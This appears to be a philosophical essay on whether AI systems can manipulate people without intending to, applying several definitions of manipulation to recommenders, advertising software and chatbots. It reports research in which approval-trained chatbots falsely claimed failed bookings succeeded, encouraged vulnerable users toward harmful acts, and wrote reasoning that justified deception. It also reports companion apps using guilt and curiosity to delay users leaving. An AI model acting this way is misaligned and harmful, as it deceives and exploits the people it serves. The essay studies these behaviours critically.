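One path through this diagram leads from the first video to her later tastes, and from there to the reward. When a path from a system's action to its reward runs through something, the system has what researchers call an instrumental control incentive over that thing. "Instrumental" means that her tastes matter only as a means to watch time. The path does not show whether it would pay to change her tastes or to leave them alone. That depends on the numbers, for example these:

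| | Cooking video | Outrage video |
|---|---|---|
| With her present tastes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| If she acquires a taste for outrage | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |

If the recommender shows her cooking videos on both evenings, she watches for 20 minutes in total. Now suppose that one outrage video is certain to make her want more. If the recommender shows her an outrage video each evening, she watches for 6 minutes on the first and 20 on the second, or 26 in total. Changing her taste loses four minutes on the first evening and gains ten on the second.

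In reality the change would be uncertain. Let *p* be the probability that the first outrage video changes her tastes, and suppose the recommender can detect on the second evening whether they have changed. It then shows outrage if they have and cooking if they have not. The expected total is 6 + 20*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 16 + 10*p*. With these numbers, trying to change her tastes gives an expected total above 20 only if it has a better than 40 per cent chance of working.

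With more evenings, a much smaller chance of success is enough. The attempt still loses four minutes, but if the new taste lasts, it adds ten minutes every later evening. Over five later evenings the expected gain is 50*p* minutes, so the attempt raises the expected total whenever *p* is above 0.08. A recommender whose reward counts only the present evening has no such incentive, because the attempt yields 6 minutes that evening instead of 10. But Carroll and colleagues warn that companies keep retraining and adjusting such programs, which might favour versions that change users in the long run.

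Researchers have refined the definition since 2019. At first it covered anything a system would gain by controlling, even if the system had no way to control it. A video app might earn more if it rained every evening, but it cannot make it rain. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) therefore proposes limiting the definition to what the system can feasibly bring about. The arrows in the diagram must also show real causes. People who see outrage videos may later like them more because the videos changed them, or because the recommender picked people whose tastes were already changing. The recommender can gain by changing people only in the first case. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that a diagram with the right probabilities but the wrong causes can give the wrong answer about incentives.

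### Why an incentive is not an intention

An incentive comes from the situation a program is in, so an untrained recommender with random settings has the same incentive as one that has trained for years. The recommender may never act on that incentive. If it starts with cooking videos and gets a steady 20 minutes, it may never learn that it could have got 26. It may also act on the incentive by accident, for example by trying an outrage video at random. Not every incentive to influence people is sinister. Carroll and colleagues mention a program that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it had no incentive to change what students believe.

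Suppose a recommender learns to show this user outrage on the first evening. It could do so in two ways. Training over millions of evenings might have left it with settings that amount to a rule, "for users like her, start with outrage". Or it might predict how each video would change her tastes and what she would watch the next evening, then compare 26 with 20. The user would see the same videos in both cases. Only the second recommender clearly plans, though the words "can be understood as" in Carroll and colleagues' definition leave some room to count the first as planning too.

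Other definitions they discuss make a sharper distinction. Hal Ashton's, based on criminal law, requires that the system had an alternative, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. The recommender that follows a rule does not meet this definition, because it predicts nothing about her tastes. Zachary Kenton and his co-authors describe an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose the company discovers that outrage videos now make people leave the app, and adds this to both recommenders' data. The one that plans can change its choice that evening, while the other keeps recommending the videos until it has lost enough users for retraining to change its rule.

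But the rule and the training process together do eventually adapt, so if we count them as one system, even an advertising algorithm might pass Kenton's test. It would still differ from Joan, who gives her relatives lavish presents without consciously intending to make them feel guilty. If a cousin told Joan that the presents only made everyone laugh, she could foresee that the next one would fail, whereas the algorithm has to send messages and wait for them to fail. Joan's giving draws on what she expects to happen, which is a reason to think that she has an intention, even if she isn't conscious of it, and that the algorithm does not.

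### Is functional intent enough?

For Baron, manipulation requires an intention to get someone to do something and too little concern for her as an agent. The recommender that plans seems to meet the first requirement, since it shows the outrage video so that the user will watch more. Whether it does depends on the dispute about minds. For an interpretationist, the recommender has the intention if a plan to keep the user watching best explains what it does, and Baron's concept then applies without change. For Keshet, "intent" in Carroll and colleagues' sense is a new technical term, so a definition of manipulation that uses it replaces Baron's requirement with a different one.

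Baron also speaks of recklessness, and in criminal law a reckless person is usually someone who knows of a risk and takes it anyway. A program could do something similar if it predicted that the user would regret her evenings but gave that prediction no weight when comparing the totals. A program that predicts only minutes could not be reckless in this way, because it has no information about the risk. A company could therefore make a careless recommender reckless just by adding a prediction of regret that the recommender ignores. People also become reckless by learning of a danger and carrying on. The program would still not fully meet Baron's second requirement, because a lack of concern is a moral failing only in something that owes people concern.

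The sealed superintelligence is the clearest case of functional intent among the four machines, since it chooses its words by their expected effect on its keepers. A chatbot that plans over many messages resembles it on a smaller scale. An advertising ranker does not resemble it in this way, because it only estimates how likely each person is to buy something and shows the advertisement with the highest estimate. Neither does the Instagram algorithm in the Cardiff example, which predicts what people will watch and click without any plan to change them. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube, Meta and other platforms seemed to be considering reinforcement learning aimed at long-term results, partly to reduce clickbait. Such a recommender would have more incentive to change its users, but it might still do so by following a learned rule, without planning.

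The companion chatbot could belong in either group. It might write that it will be lonely because characters in novels say such things when someone leaves, which requires no incentive. Training that rewarded long conversations might have made the sentence more likely without any plan by the chatbot. Or the chatbot might have worked out, from what this user has told it, that guilt would keep her there. The sentence would be the same in each case, so to tell them apart an investigator would have to know how the company trained the chatbot, read whatever reasoning it writes out, or change the situation and see whether its tactics change too.

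## Can manipulation be defined by the influence and what explains it?

If a chatbot says it will be lonely and a user stays up half an hour longer as a result, she loses that sleep whether or not the chatbot planned to keep her there. In 2014, Anne Barnhill and Allen Wood each published a definition of manipulation that depends on what happens to the person influenced, not on what the influencer has in mind. If either definition is right, a machine could manipulate someone without having a mind.

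### Two definitions without a state of mind

In her 2012 workshop draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill starts from Noggle's theory that a manipulator tries to move another person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideal settings. She objects that this describes only attempted manipulation. Manipulating someone means succeeding in affecting them, so a definition has to include the effect.

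In Barnhill's clearest example, someone selling a house bakes cookies before a viewing because the smell will make visitors keener to buy. A baker puts a fresh batch by an open window to bring people in from the street. She thinks the seller manipulates people and the baker doesn't, though both use the smell in the same way, because a nice smell is a bad reason to buy a house but a good enough reason to buy a cookie.

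Barnhill also had to account for cases in which one person encourages another to be selfish. In one of her fictional examples, an adviser tells President Bush that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected, so Bush approves torture and invades Iraq. Bush's motives are terrible, but the adviser has only given him information. If the adviser had instead flattered Bush's image of himself as a cowboy who makes hard choices, that would have been manipulation. Barnhill explains that appeals to people's self-interest typically serve their interests, even when those people are already too selfish, whereas appeals to their insecurity typically do not.

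The draft still required a manipulator to act intentionally, and it measured the target against the manipulator's own ideals. Barnhill's 2014 definition mentions neither intention nor the manipulator's ideals. It defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them in a way that typically isn't in her self-interest, or probably isn't in the circumstances. "Directly" is meant to exclude methods such as slipping someone a drug, though Barnhill admits in the draft that the word is imprecise.

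A video recommender can meet this definition without wanting anything. If it keeps a tired teenager watching until three in the morning, she wants the next video more than she has reason to, and staying up is not in her interest.

Wood describes manipulation as influence that bypasses or subverts a person's rational decision-making and disrupts ways of choosing that she would endorse if she thought about them clearly. The teenager would probably not endorse letting a queue of videos determine when she sleeps, so the recommender meets Wood's definition too. The word "subverts" matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, none of Irving's tactics would count if manipulation had to bypass reasoning completely, the way people imagine subliminal advertising does. After he makes Tonya feel guilty, she still thinks about what to do, but less well.

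### Advertising and advertisers

Wood accepts that his definition allows manipulation without a manipulator and gives markets and advertising as examples. Baron replies that advertisers, not advertising, manipulate people.

Her reply works well for a campaign that somebody planned. If a copywriter frightens parents about germs to sell soap, we don't need to say that the poster manipulates them too. The reply works less well for the psychiatrist who asked only for more patients and whose software found by itself the hours when depressed people feel worst.

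Markets are an even harder case for Baron. Suppose the shops in a town put all sorts of things beside the till, for no particular reason. Those that happen to put sweets there earn slightly more and are less likely to close. After twenty years there are sweets at every till, and tired parents buy them to quiet their children. This could happen without any shopkeeper planning it.

Another reply to Wood is that advertising seldom manipulates anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Robert Arrington argued this in 1982, and in 1997 Michael Phillips drew on a large body of evidence to argue that critics greatly overestimate the power of advertising. Neither was writing about software that tailors each advertisement to the person seeing it.

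### Jane and Daniel

Both definitions count too many things as manipulation. In an example used by Pepp and her co-authors, Jane mistakes a streak of mud for a crack in the pavement. The mud has given her a false belief, and if she steps into the road to avoid the crack, the belief is also not in her interest. Yet nobody would say that the mud manipulated her.

Their other example is Daniel, who has been sober for three months after leaving a partner he drank heavily with. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very much like his former partner, and suddenly longs to get drunk and relive the early days of the relationship. The stranger has affected Daniel's desires without giving him any reason to drink, and drinking would be terrible for him. But the stranger has not manipulated Daniel, and may not even have noticed him.

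Baron has an easy explanation: neither the mud nor the stranger intended anything. Anyone who wants to define manipulation without intentions needs a different explanation. Barnhill's requirement that the influence be direct is unlikely to help, since she counts the smell of baking as direct, and the sight of a face across a restaurant is no less direct.

### The explanatory condition

Pepp and her co-authors look at why the influential feature is there. In their article for Cardiff University, they say that a feature or piece of behaviour counts as manipulation only if it tends to influence others in ways that bypass their rational decision-making and its presence is "partly explained by its tendency to have this kind of influence".

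Something's effects can help explain why it is there even if nobody intended them. A joke may go round an office for years because it makes people laugh, though nobody decided to preserve it. The word "partly" allows for other explanations alongside the effect. A salesman may mention that other buyers are interested because it is true and also because it makes people panic.

The mud that fooled Jane might be there because a lorry dropped it. It would be there even if nobody ever mistook mud for a crack, so it does not meet the condition. But if a shopkeeper had painted a crack on the pavement to steer people past his window, the paint would be there because it misleads them.

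Daniel's likely reaction does not explain why the stranger's face looks the way it does. The stranger is in the restaurant because he wanted dinner. If Daniel's former partner had sent him there, hoping that Daniel would start drinking again, his presence would meet the condition, though his face still would not. Most people would agree that Daniel had then been manipulated and that the former partner was responsible.

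The sweets beside the tills also meet the condition, since part of the reason they are there is that they get parents to buy what they would otherwise have refused. Some effects of a market do not meet it. If a drought doubles the price of bread and people panic and buy ten loaves, the price is high because of the drought, not because high prices make people panic.

The sealed superintelligence meets the condition by planning. It predicts that hope will cloud its keeper's judgement, so it tells him that it could cure his daughter. Planning is therefore one way a tendency can explain a behaviour, which may be why human manipulation so often involves intention. Joan's lavish presents would also meet the condition if she gives them because they make her relatives feel guilty, whether or not she knows it.

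The explanatory condition is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient, so a full definition would need further conditions. A fire alarm is loud because a loud noise gets people moving before they have thought about it, but it manipulates nobody. Barnhill describes a stranger at a clearance sale who grabs the same coat as another shopper, glares at her and tells her to let go or be sorry. He does this because it frightens people rather than appealing to their judgement, and she lets go. Barnhill calls this intimidation and has to exclude it from her definition explicitly.

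### Is it enough to win clicks?

An advertising algorithm does not track why people buy, so it might seem that sales alone explain its choices, not any tendency to cloud people's judgement.

Suppose a program shows an advertisement for a loan to 1,000 people at noon and to another 1,000 at two in the morning. Ten people take out the loan at noon and thirty at night, so the program moves the advertisement to the night. In one version, the night-time borrowers are shift workers who have compared the terms and are happy with their decision. In the other, twenty of the thirty cancel the next morning. The program has the same sales figures in both versions and makes the same choice.

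But the program's choice has a different explanation in each version. In the second, the advertisement did better at night only because it reached people who were too tired to judge the loan properly. If the program had counted only the loans that people kept, it would have recorded ten at noon and ten at night, and would not have moved the advertisement. Among the shift workers, it would still have moved it.

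An objector could say that the program still selects only for sales, and that poor judgement comes along by accident. The philosopher Elliott Sober gives the example of a toy that sorts balls by size. The smallest balls, which all happen to be green, fall to the bottom, but the toy doesn't sort by colour. Tiredness is different because it helps to produce the night-time sales, whereas being green doesn't help a ball fall through the holes. It seems enough, then, that a feature wins clicks by making people choose badly. Pepp and her co-authors appear to agree, since they explain the Instagram algorithm's choice of far-right videos partly by the fact that the videos get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to.

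This makes the condition harder to apply. A company's records may show that an advertisement sold well without showing how it affected anyone's thinking, so an investigator would also need evidence such as the cancellations.

### A chatbot trained on approval

Researchers can most easily explain a machine's behavior when they have trained it themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that already had safety training and seldom gave harmful answers. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers adjusted the chatbot to make approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

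In one kind, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to rate the chatbot lower for admitting it. With training, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether he really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

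The remark about the weather fits the explanatory condition well. The chatbot makes such remarks because they helped it avoid bad ratings by raising doubts that had nothing to do with the real problem. The researchers also removed from the training data any conversation that another model judged harmful. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings, but learned to steer users away from making them. When one way of hiding the failure was no longer rewarded, training produced another, which makes it more likely that the effect on users explains the behaviour.

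The study's most alarming conversations are harder to classify. In exchanges resembling therapy, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. They approved of the chatbot if it encouraged them, and it learned to do so. But these users rated a single reply, which they liked because it told them what they wanted to hear. The chatbot would have received the same thumbs-up if they had then decided to stay sober. So at most, the chatbot encourages vulnerable people because this gets them to approve of bad advice, not because it leads them to take drugs.

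In another kind of conversation, users were undecided about something, such as whether to try smoking. The researchers set up the simulation so that a user who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise the ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The chatbot gives this advice because of what it gets people to do, and the advice works by keeping relevant reasons from them. This is the study's best match for the explanatory condition, but Williams and colleagues describe the set-up as unrealistic.

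The researchers also varied the share of users in the therapy-like conversations who would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent would, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the others proper advice. This pattern would be hard to explain without mentioning the effect on the users it picked out. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change in the chatbot after it learned this.

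Williams and colleagues then had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning privately before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often expressed a willingness to deceive the user for his own benefit. They point out that such reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply. This uncertainty matters a great deal if manipulation requires an intention, but much less under the explanatory condition, because the history of the ratings already explains why the chatbot gives the advice.

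No real people took part in the study. It shows that this kind of training can produce behaviour that looks manipulative, and the researchers found the same with larger models from Google. It cannot show how often companies' chatbots have learned such behaviour.

### Companions that delay goodbyes

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six commercial companion apps. A language model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the replies.

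Five of the apps answered an average of 37.4 per cent of goodbyes with an attempt to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellbeing, never did this.

To measure the effect of such messages, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to the researchers' own chatbot for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave each person one of six replies, chosen at random. The person could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

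| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed afterwards | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Says that it exists only for the user and needs her | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Protests that she is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Complains that she has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabs her by the arm, in words, and forbids her to go | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
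| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

All five attempts to keep people chatting after they said goodbye worked. The researchers' analysis linked the extra messages mainly to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Guilt explained none of the effect, even when the chatbot said that it needed the user, though fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot may be too short for guilt to develop. Most of the people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. One offered to return "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". The participants had said goodbye because the study told them to, so people who really need to go may be harder to delay.

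It is also not obvious whether these messages bypass anyone's reasoning. It is reasonable to be curious about what a friend wants to say before you go. But if the chatbot has no particular information to give and has only made the user wonder, her curiosity is more like the house buyers' response to the cookies. Similarly, politeness is a good reason to let a friend finish her sentence, but a bad reason to stay up with a chatbot if it cannot be offended.

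According to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the research, curiosity is less effective at keeping people in a conversation when they think the message is meant to manipulate them. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, quotes De Freitas as saying that people are not very good at noticing manipulation when the chatbot mentions one more thing. But in a later experiment, people who only read the exchange rated that reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

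### Why are the messages there?

The experiment shows what the messages do, but not why the apps produce them. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the messages come from training, developers' instructions or an unplanned effect of adjusting the models, and whether the designers know how common they are.

If developers told their characters to resist goodbyes because it keeps users in the app, the messages meet the explanatory condition, and the developers are manipulators in the ordinary sense. If a company rewarded its chatbot for long conversations and it learned to resist goodbyes as a result, the messages also meet the condition, though no one planned them. But the characters may only be imitating possessive lovers in their training text, in which case they might send the same messages even if doing so had never kept anyone in the app longer.

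Popularity could also have selected the characters that cling to people. Users of Character.ai write many of its characters, and in three of the apps the researchers picked popular characters that appeared on the screen. If characters that cling hold people's attention, and so become popular and appear on more screens, clinging is common among those characters because it holds attention, even if the people who wrote them only meant to write a jealous boyfriend.

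The companies certainly have an incentive to use these messages. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas describes a goodbye as a moment that an app funded by engagement is "tempted to leverage". But an incentive does not explain a message unless someone or something acted on it, and how often the apps used these messages doesn't follow their sources of income very closely. Chai, which carried advertisements, used them least of the five apps that used them at all, while Replika, which carried none, used them more than twice as often. Flourish used none, which shows that companion apps can do without them, but it differs from the others in too many ways to show why the others use them.

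Williams and colleagues could compare their chatbot before and after training. For a companion app, an investigator would need similar evidence, such as the instructions given to the characters, or replies to goodbyes from before and after the company started training for engagement. Without it, De Freitas and colleagues have good evidence that the messages influence people in a way that seems manipulative, but they haven't tested the explanatory condition.

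### Borrowed lines, accidents and flowers

An invented case shows where the condition needs to be more precise. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on novels and letters and never checks how long its users stay. The chatbot says it will be lonely if the user leaves, because rejected lovers in those texts say so. The lovers say it partly because real people do, and real people say it partly because it makes others feel guilty. If the explanation of the chatbot's line can include why real people say it, then the line is there partly because it makes people feel guilty, and the condition excludes very few of the guilt trips a language model might produce.

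A better question is why this chatbot keeps saying the line. If users stopped responding to the line, this chatbot would say it just as often, whereas a chatbot regularly retrained for long conversations would probably say it less. On this reading, only the retrained one meets the condition.

Something a machine does only once is harder to judge. Suppose a recommender shows one user an outrage video at random, and she stays up watching. The recommender did not choose the video because it tends to keep people up, so the choice does not meet the condition. If the recommender learns from her response and shows the same video to ten thousand others, those choices do meet it. But she may feel just as manipulated as they do, so it seems odd to say that only they were manipulated.

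But people are like this too. A child hurts herself and cries, and her father gives her a biscuit. Weeks later she cries when nothing hurts, because she wants another one. The father may see and feel exactly the same thing both times, but people would suspect manipulation only the second time.

A chatbot can also produce a sentence that nobody has seen before. A new sentence has no past effects that could explain it, but the habit that produced it may have them. Williams and colleagues found that what their chatbot learned in some situations often carried over to others. Suppose training for approval taught a chatbot to play down bad news about bookings, and it then plays down bad news about a medical test for the first time. The new reply comes from a habit that training strengthened because of its effect on people, which seems enough to meet the condition. If a chatbot with no such habit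 produces a chance combination of words that happens to upset a user, the case is more like Jane's streak of mud.

The condition might also seem to count flowers as manipulators. Some orchids look and smell like female wasps because this fools males, which try to mate with them and carry off their pollen. Pepp and her co-authors can reply that manipulation bypasses rational decision-making, which wasps presumably lack. But this reply does not work when the target is human. Suppose that over the centuries people gave more food to dogs with pleading eyes, and those dogs had more puppies as a result. A man who has sworn not to feed his dog at the table looks at it and gives in. He has acted against his better judgement, and the dog's eyes look that way partly because they have this effect on people.

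Many owners would call the dog manipulative, but few would say that of the shape of its eyes. A definition could capture this difference by requiring that a manipulator be able to change its behaviour when that behaviour stops working. A dog can learn that pleading gets it nothing and try barking instead, but it cannot change the shape of its eyes. A recommender could also meet this further requirement, as long as its makers keep retraining it.

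## What other definitions of manipulation leave intentions out?

Under the explanatory condition, an advertising program manipulates people only if its advertisements succeed partly by clouding their judgement. Michael Klenk's indifference view, set out in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), is broader. It defines manipulation as influence that has a goal but whose method is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the target. A program that selects only for sales would meet this definition even if all its customers had good reasons to buy, because it would have kept the same advertisements if they had bought for bad reasons.

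### What does it take to reveal a reason?

Suppose a car salesman has a customer with small children, and one of his cars has unusually good brakes. He could show her the brake tests because they bear on her decision, or he could ask her to imagine her colleagues' faces when she drives up because that line sells cars. He is trying to show her a reason only in the first case. Klenk treats this as separate from whether she has a reason to buy the car and whether the salesman cares if she does. A salesman who sincerely thinks the car is right for her still manipulates her if he talks about her colleagues only because it works.

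It also makes no difference whether the customer ends up seeing the reason. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) accepts that someone who tries to reveal reasons and fails is not manipulating, while someone who has another aim and reveals reasons by chance is. He therefore thinks the insincere environmental politician manipulates her voters, even though her arguments are good.

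Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar has to keep track of the truth because he wants people to believe something false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. In Noggle's 1996 theory, a manipulator is like the liar because he departs from a standard he has in mind. Klenk thinks most manipulators are more like the bullshitter. For example, a fraudster who texts a mother, pretending to be her child in trouble, wants her money and would tell her the truth if that paid better. Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness", but changed the word to "indifference" because people took him to mean that manipulators are lazy, when many of them plan their work carefully.

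This definition doesn't require the influence to be hidden. One of Klenk's examples is Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is getting them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. If manipulation had to be hidden, Zaire's expertise would mean that nobody was manipulating her. Klenk thinks that whether someone is manipulated shouldn't depend on what they notice, since the advertisers do the same thing either way. He also worries that if seeing through manipulation made it disappear, a government could claim to be fighting it just by teaching the public to be more alert, without restraining any manipulators.

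### Functions that nobody intended

Klenk's 2021 definition still required a manipulator to have aims. To cover machines, he now allows a function to take the place of an aim. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of website software that tests several designs on visitors and automatically installs the most successful one. For instance, 1,000 subscribers who want to cancel might see a page with a cancel button, while another 1,000 see a page that tells them to telephone during office hours. If 900 of the first group leave but only 300 of the second, the software installs the telephone page. That page now has the function of keeping subscribers from leaving, because that effect is why the software kept it, even if the website's owner has never looked at it.

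Designers call such a page a roach motel, after a trap that cockroaches can enter but not leave. The subscribers do not stay by accident, and the page is not there to show them any reason for staying, so the page meets both parts of the definition. Klenk suggests that the owner acts manipulatively because he did not care how the software got its results, but he thinks that a system can function manipulatively too. YouTube's recommender offers people whatever will keep them watching, and if it offers someone an extremist video, the explanation does not include any reason the video gives them to watch it. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), Klenk accepts the statement that the recommender "wants" people to stay, but only as a metaphor for what it optimises.

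Sometimes a person did intend the influence. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, said that its creators knew they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology. Klenk replies that Parker's intentions are only loosely connected to what any one user sees, and that this connection is hard to trace, while the design's function is much easier to establish. That seems right about most of what appears in a feed, though it does not make Parker any less responsible for the design.

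In early 2024, Klenk described chatbots that optimise their influence on users as a possible future development. Later that year, Williams and colleagues trained such a chatbot. Its remark about the weather in New York had the function of avoiding a bad rating, so the remark was manipulative on Klenk's view.

### Can a machine be careless if it could never care?

Klenk once argued that technology must be manipulative because it cannot care about anyone's reasons, but he later became unsure. Perhaps neither "manipulative" nor its opposite applies to something that cannot care, just as a stone is neither honest nor dishonest.

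If functions matter, a machine does not need to care about anyone to avoid being manipulative. If the makers of the health service's vaccination chatbot designed it to answer accurately so that people could see the reasons for and against vaccination, that design explains its answers. A company could also train a chatbot to favour replies that reveal reasons, by checking whether users can correctly explain both sides of a decision after talking to it. A companion chatbot trained only to prolong conversations would have no such history. We could then call only the companion chatbot indifferent, though none of the three has any attitude to its users.

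But "indifference" then describes only how a machine came to behave as it does. The comparison with bullshit weakens, because a bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't. It is also harder to call indifference a fault in the machine, as it would be in a person. This may not trouble Klenk, who does not think manipulation is wrong by definition. He suspects, for instance, that parents often do nothing wrong when they manipulate small children.

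A more serious problem is that the definition covers too much. When criticising a different theory, Klenk agrees that Noggle's example of dressing up for a job interview does not look like manipulation. But a candidate who wears a suit because suits get people hired has chosen it for its effect, not to show the interviewer a reason, so the definition seems to count this as manipulation. Klenk could reply that the suit shows that the candidate takes the job seriously, but many candidates would wear one even if it didn't. A toy that plays lullabies above a cot also seems to meet the definition, because its function is to send a baby to sleep and it does not do so by revealing reasons. Klenk accepts that much ordinary buying and selling will be manipulative on his view, and replies that manipulation can be harmless. This answers the worry that he condemns too many people, but not the worry that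 the candidate and the toy are not manipulating anyone. He admits that his view still has to avoid classing too many AI systems as manipulative.

### Behaviour that an injustice explains

The indifference view is about manipulating, and we learn very little from it about the person being manipulated. Klenk covers that person in a separate account, on which behaviour is manipulated if and only if, and because, an injustice explains it in the right way. He counts beliefs, desires and feelings as behaviour, as well as actions.

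Klenk's main example is Othello, whom Iago convinces that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful, and who then kills her. Iago wrongs Othello by influencing him with no concern for whether he sees good reasons, and this wrong explains Othello's belief and therefore the killing. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how he came to believe it. If Iago had been honest and Othello had got the idea from a bad dream, his jealousy would have been tragic but not manipulated. On this account, Othello's belief would also be manipulated if Iago were a cyborg without intentions, even if such a cyborg cannot manipulate anyone in the active sense.

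For this to work, there must be injustices that nobody is committing. Klenk takes an example from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. In the 1970s, many women could not understand their experiences of sexual harassment or explain them to others, partly because the language had no adequate words for it. This was unjust, even though no particular person was keeping the words from them. Klenk argues that technology can contribute to injustice in a similar way. If people are entitled to the truth, and a recommender makes them more likely to believe falsehoods, then someone who comes to believe that the 2020 American election was rigged may be manipulated. He even applies the account to low road underpasses that keep some people from reaching a public beach. Since everyone in the city is entitled to use the beach, he concludes that the architecture manipulates those who cannot reach it.

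Klenk also argues from what people say about manipulation. In an unpublished experiment by Klenk, Xun Liu and Jeff Hancock, participants agreed that stories like Othello's involved manipulation but disagreed about whether the victims had been deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. If just one of these defined manipulation, many participants would be wrong about what manipulation is. Klenk thinks this unlikely because humans evolved to be fairly good at noticing cheats. All the stories plausibly involve an injustice, so perhaps the participants were all responding to that. But injustice was not among the four descriptions they were given. People can also be good at noticing cheats without knowing what defines cheating, just as they can recognise a friend's voice without being able to describe it.

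### The hostage and the strikers

Klenk considers a difficult case from the philosopher David Enoch. A kidnapper keeps a woman in a cellar with almost nothing in it but a piano. She plays it to pass the time and eventually comes to love it. An injustice led to her love, but nobody would say that this love was manipulated. Klenk answers that the injustice does not explain her love in the right way, because she would have come to love the piano in similar circumstances without any injustice, for example if snow had trapped her for months in a cottage with one.

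Othello's case seems to fail the same test. Suppose that Iago had honestly but wrongly believed that Desdemona was unfaithful, and had shown Othello the same evidence in the same words. Othello would have believed him just as firmly. If we can replace the kidnapper with snow, we should be able to replace the scheming Iago with a mistaken one, and then the injustice does not explain Othello's jealousy either. Klenk says that a full answer would need a theory of what makes an explanation relevant. One possible answer is that Iago chose his words to make Othello jealous, whereas the kidnapper did not choose the cellar to make his hostage love music. But this difference is about why the influence was there, and it would remain even if neither man had done anything unjust.

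Klenk's test also counts some cases as manipulation when it shouldn't. Suppose a warehouse pays its workers less than their contracts promise, and they go on strike when they find out. The injustice directly explains the strike, since if the workers had agreed to the lower wage, they would have had no such grievance and would have kept working. But the strikers are not manipulated, because they understand what the company did to them and respond sensibly. Klenk discusses someone who wants to be thanked after being unfairly denied thanks, and says that this desire was probably there all along. The workers' desire to strike, however, was new, even if they had always wanted fair pay.

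The underpass is a related difficulty, because it keeps people from the beach as a locked gate would, without affecting their judgement at all. To exclude the strikers and the underpass, Klenk could require that the injustice influence people by distorting how they think. He would then need a theory of which influences distort thinking, and the requirement of injustice might add little to the definition.

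Another question is whether manipulation always involves an injustice. Nathan Wildman suggested a case in which Iago and Othello play chess. Iago feigns an attack on one side of the board, Othello defends that side, and Iago wins on the other. Klenk says that Othello was fooled but not manipulated, because the rules allow such tricks. Yet Iago chose his moves because they would work, not to show Othello reasons, so he seems to be a manipulator on the indifference view. Klenk would have to either say that Iago manipulated Othello although Othello was not manipulated, or limit the indifference view to situations in which people owe each other reasons.

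### Choices that people would endorse

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024) defines manipulation by AI-produced statements in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, which *Philosophical Studies* published in 2025. He calls a statement manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to lead the person addressed away from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning that she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to the choice and has had enough time to think about it. Tarsney does not assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions. He keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could roughly reproduce them and ask real people what they would endorse, instead of deciding for them what is good.

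One of his examples is a car maker that advertises a safety award its car has won but doesn't mention that a rival's car has won one from a more credible organisation. Suppose an AI system writes this advertisement and shows it to 100 people who would otherwise have bought the rival's car, and thirty of them switch. Researchers then give those thirty people everything publicly known about both cars and two weeks to think. If twenty-five of them now say that the rival's car would have been the better choice, the advertisement is manipulative, even though it is true, because it tends to lead people away from choices they would endorse. The same advertisement would not be manipulative if twenty-five of them were glad they had switched, perhaps because repairs are cheaper.

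Many people would regard this advertisement as ordinary marketing. Tarsney agrees that we tolerate such behaviour in one another. We also expect a lawyer to tell the jury she is confident they will find her client innocent, whatever she really thinks. People have learned to allow for this, and since nobody is vastly better at persuasion than everyone else, the damage is usually limited. But an AI system could write a different message for each of millions of people, and might become extremely persuasive without ever saying anything false. People may also come to trust AI without checking it. Tarsney says he trusts his navigation app so blindly that it could easily send him past particular restaurants. He therefore wants stricter standards for AI than for people. He also repeats a 2021 argument by Owain Evans and co-authors that such standards would be easier to enforce on AI, and that protecting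 an AI's right to lie matters less than protecting a person's.

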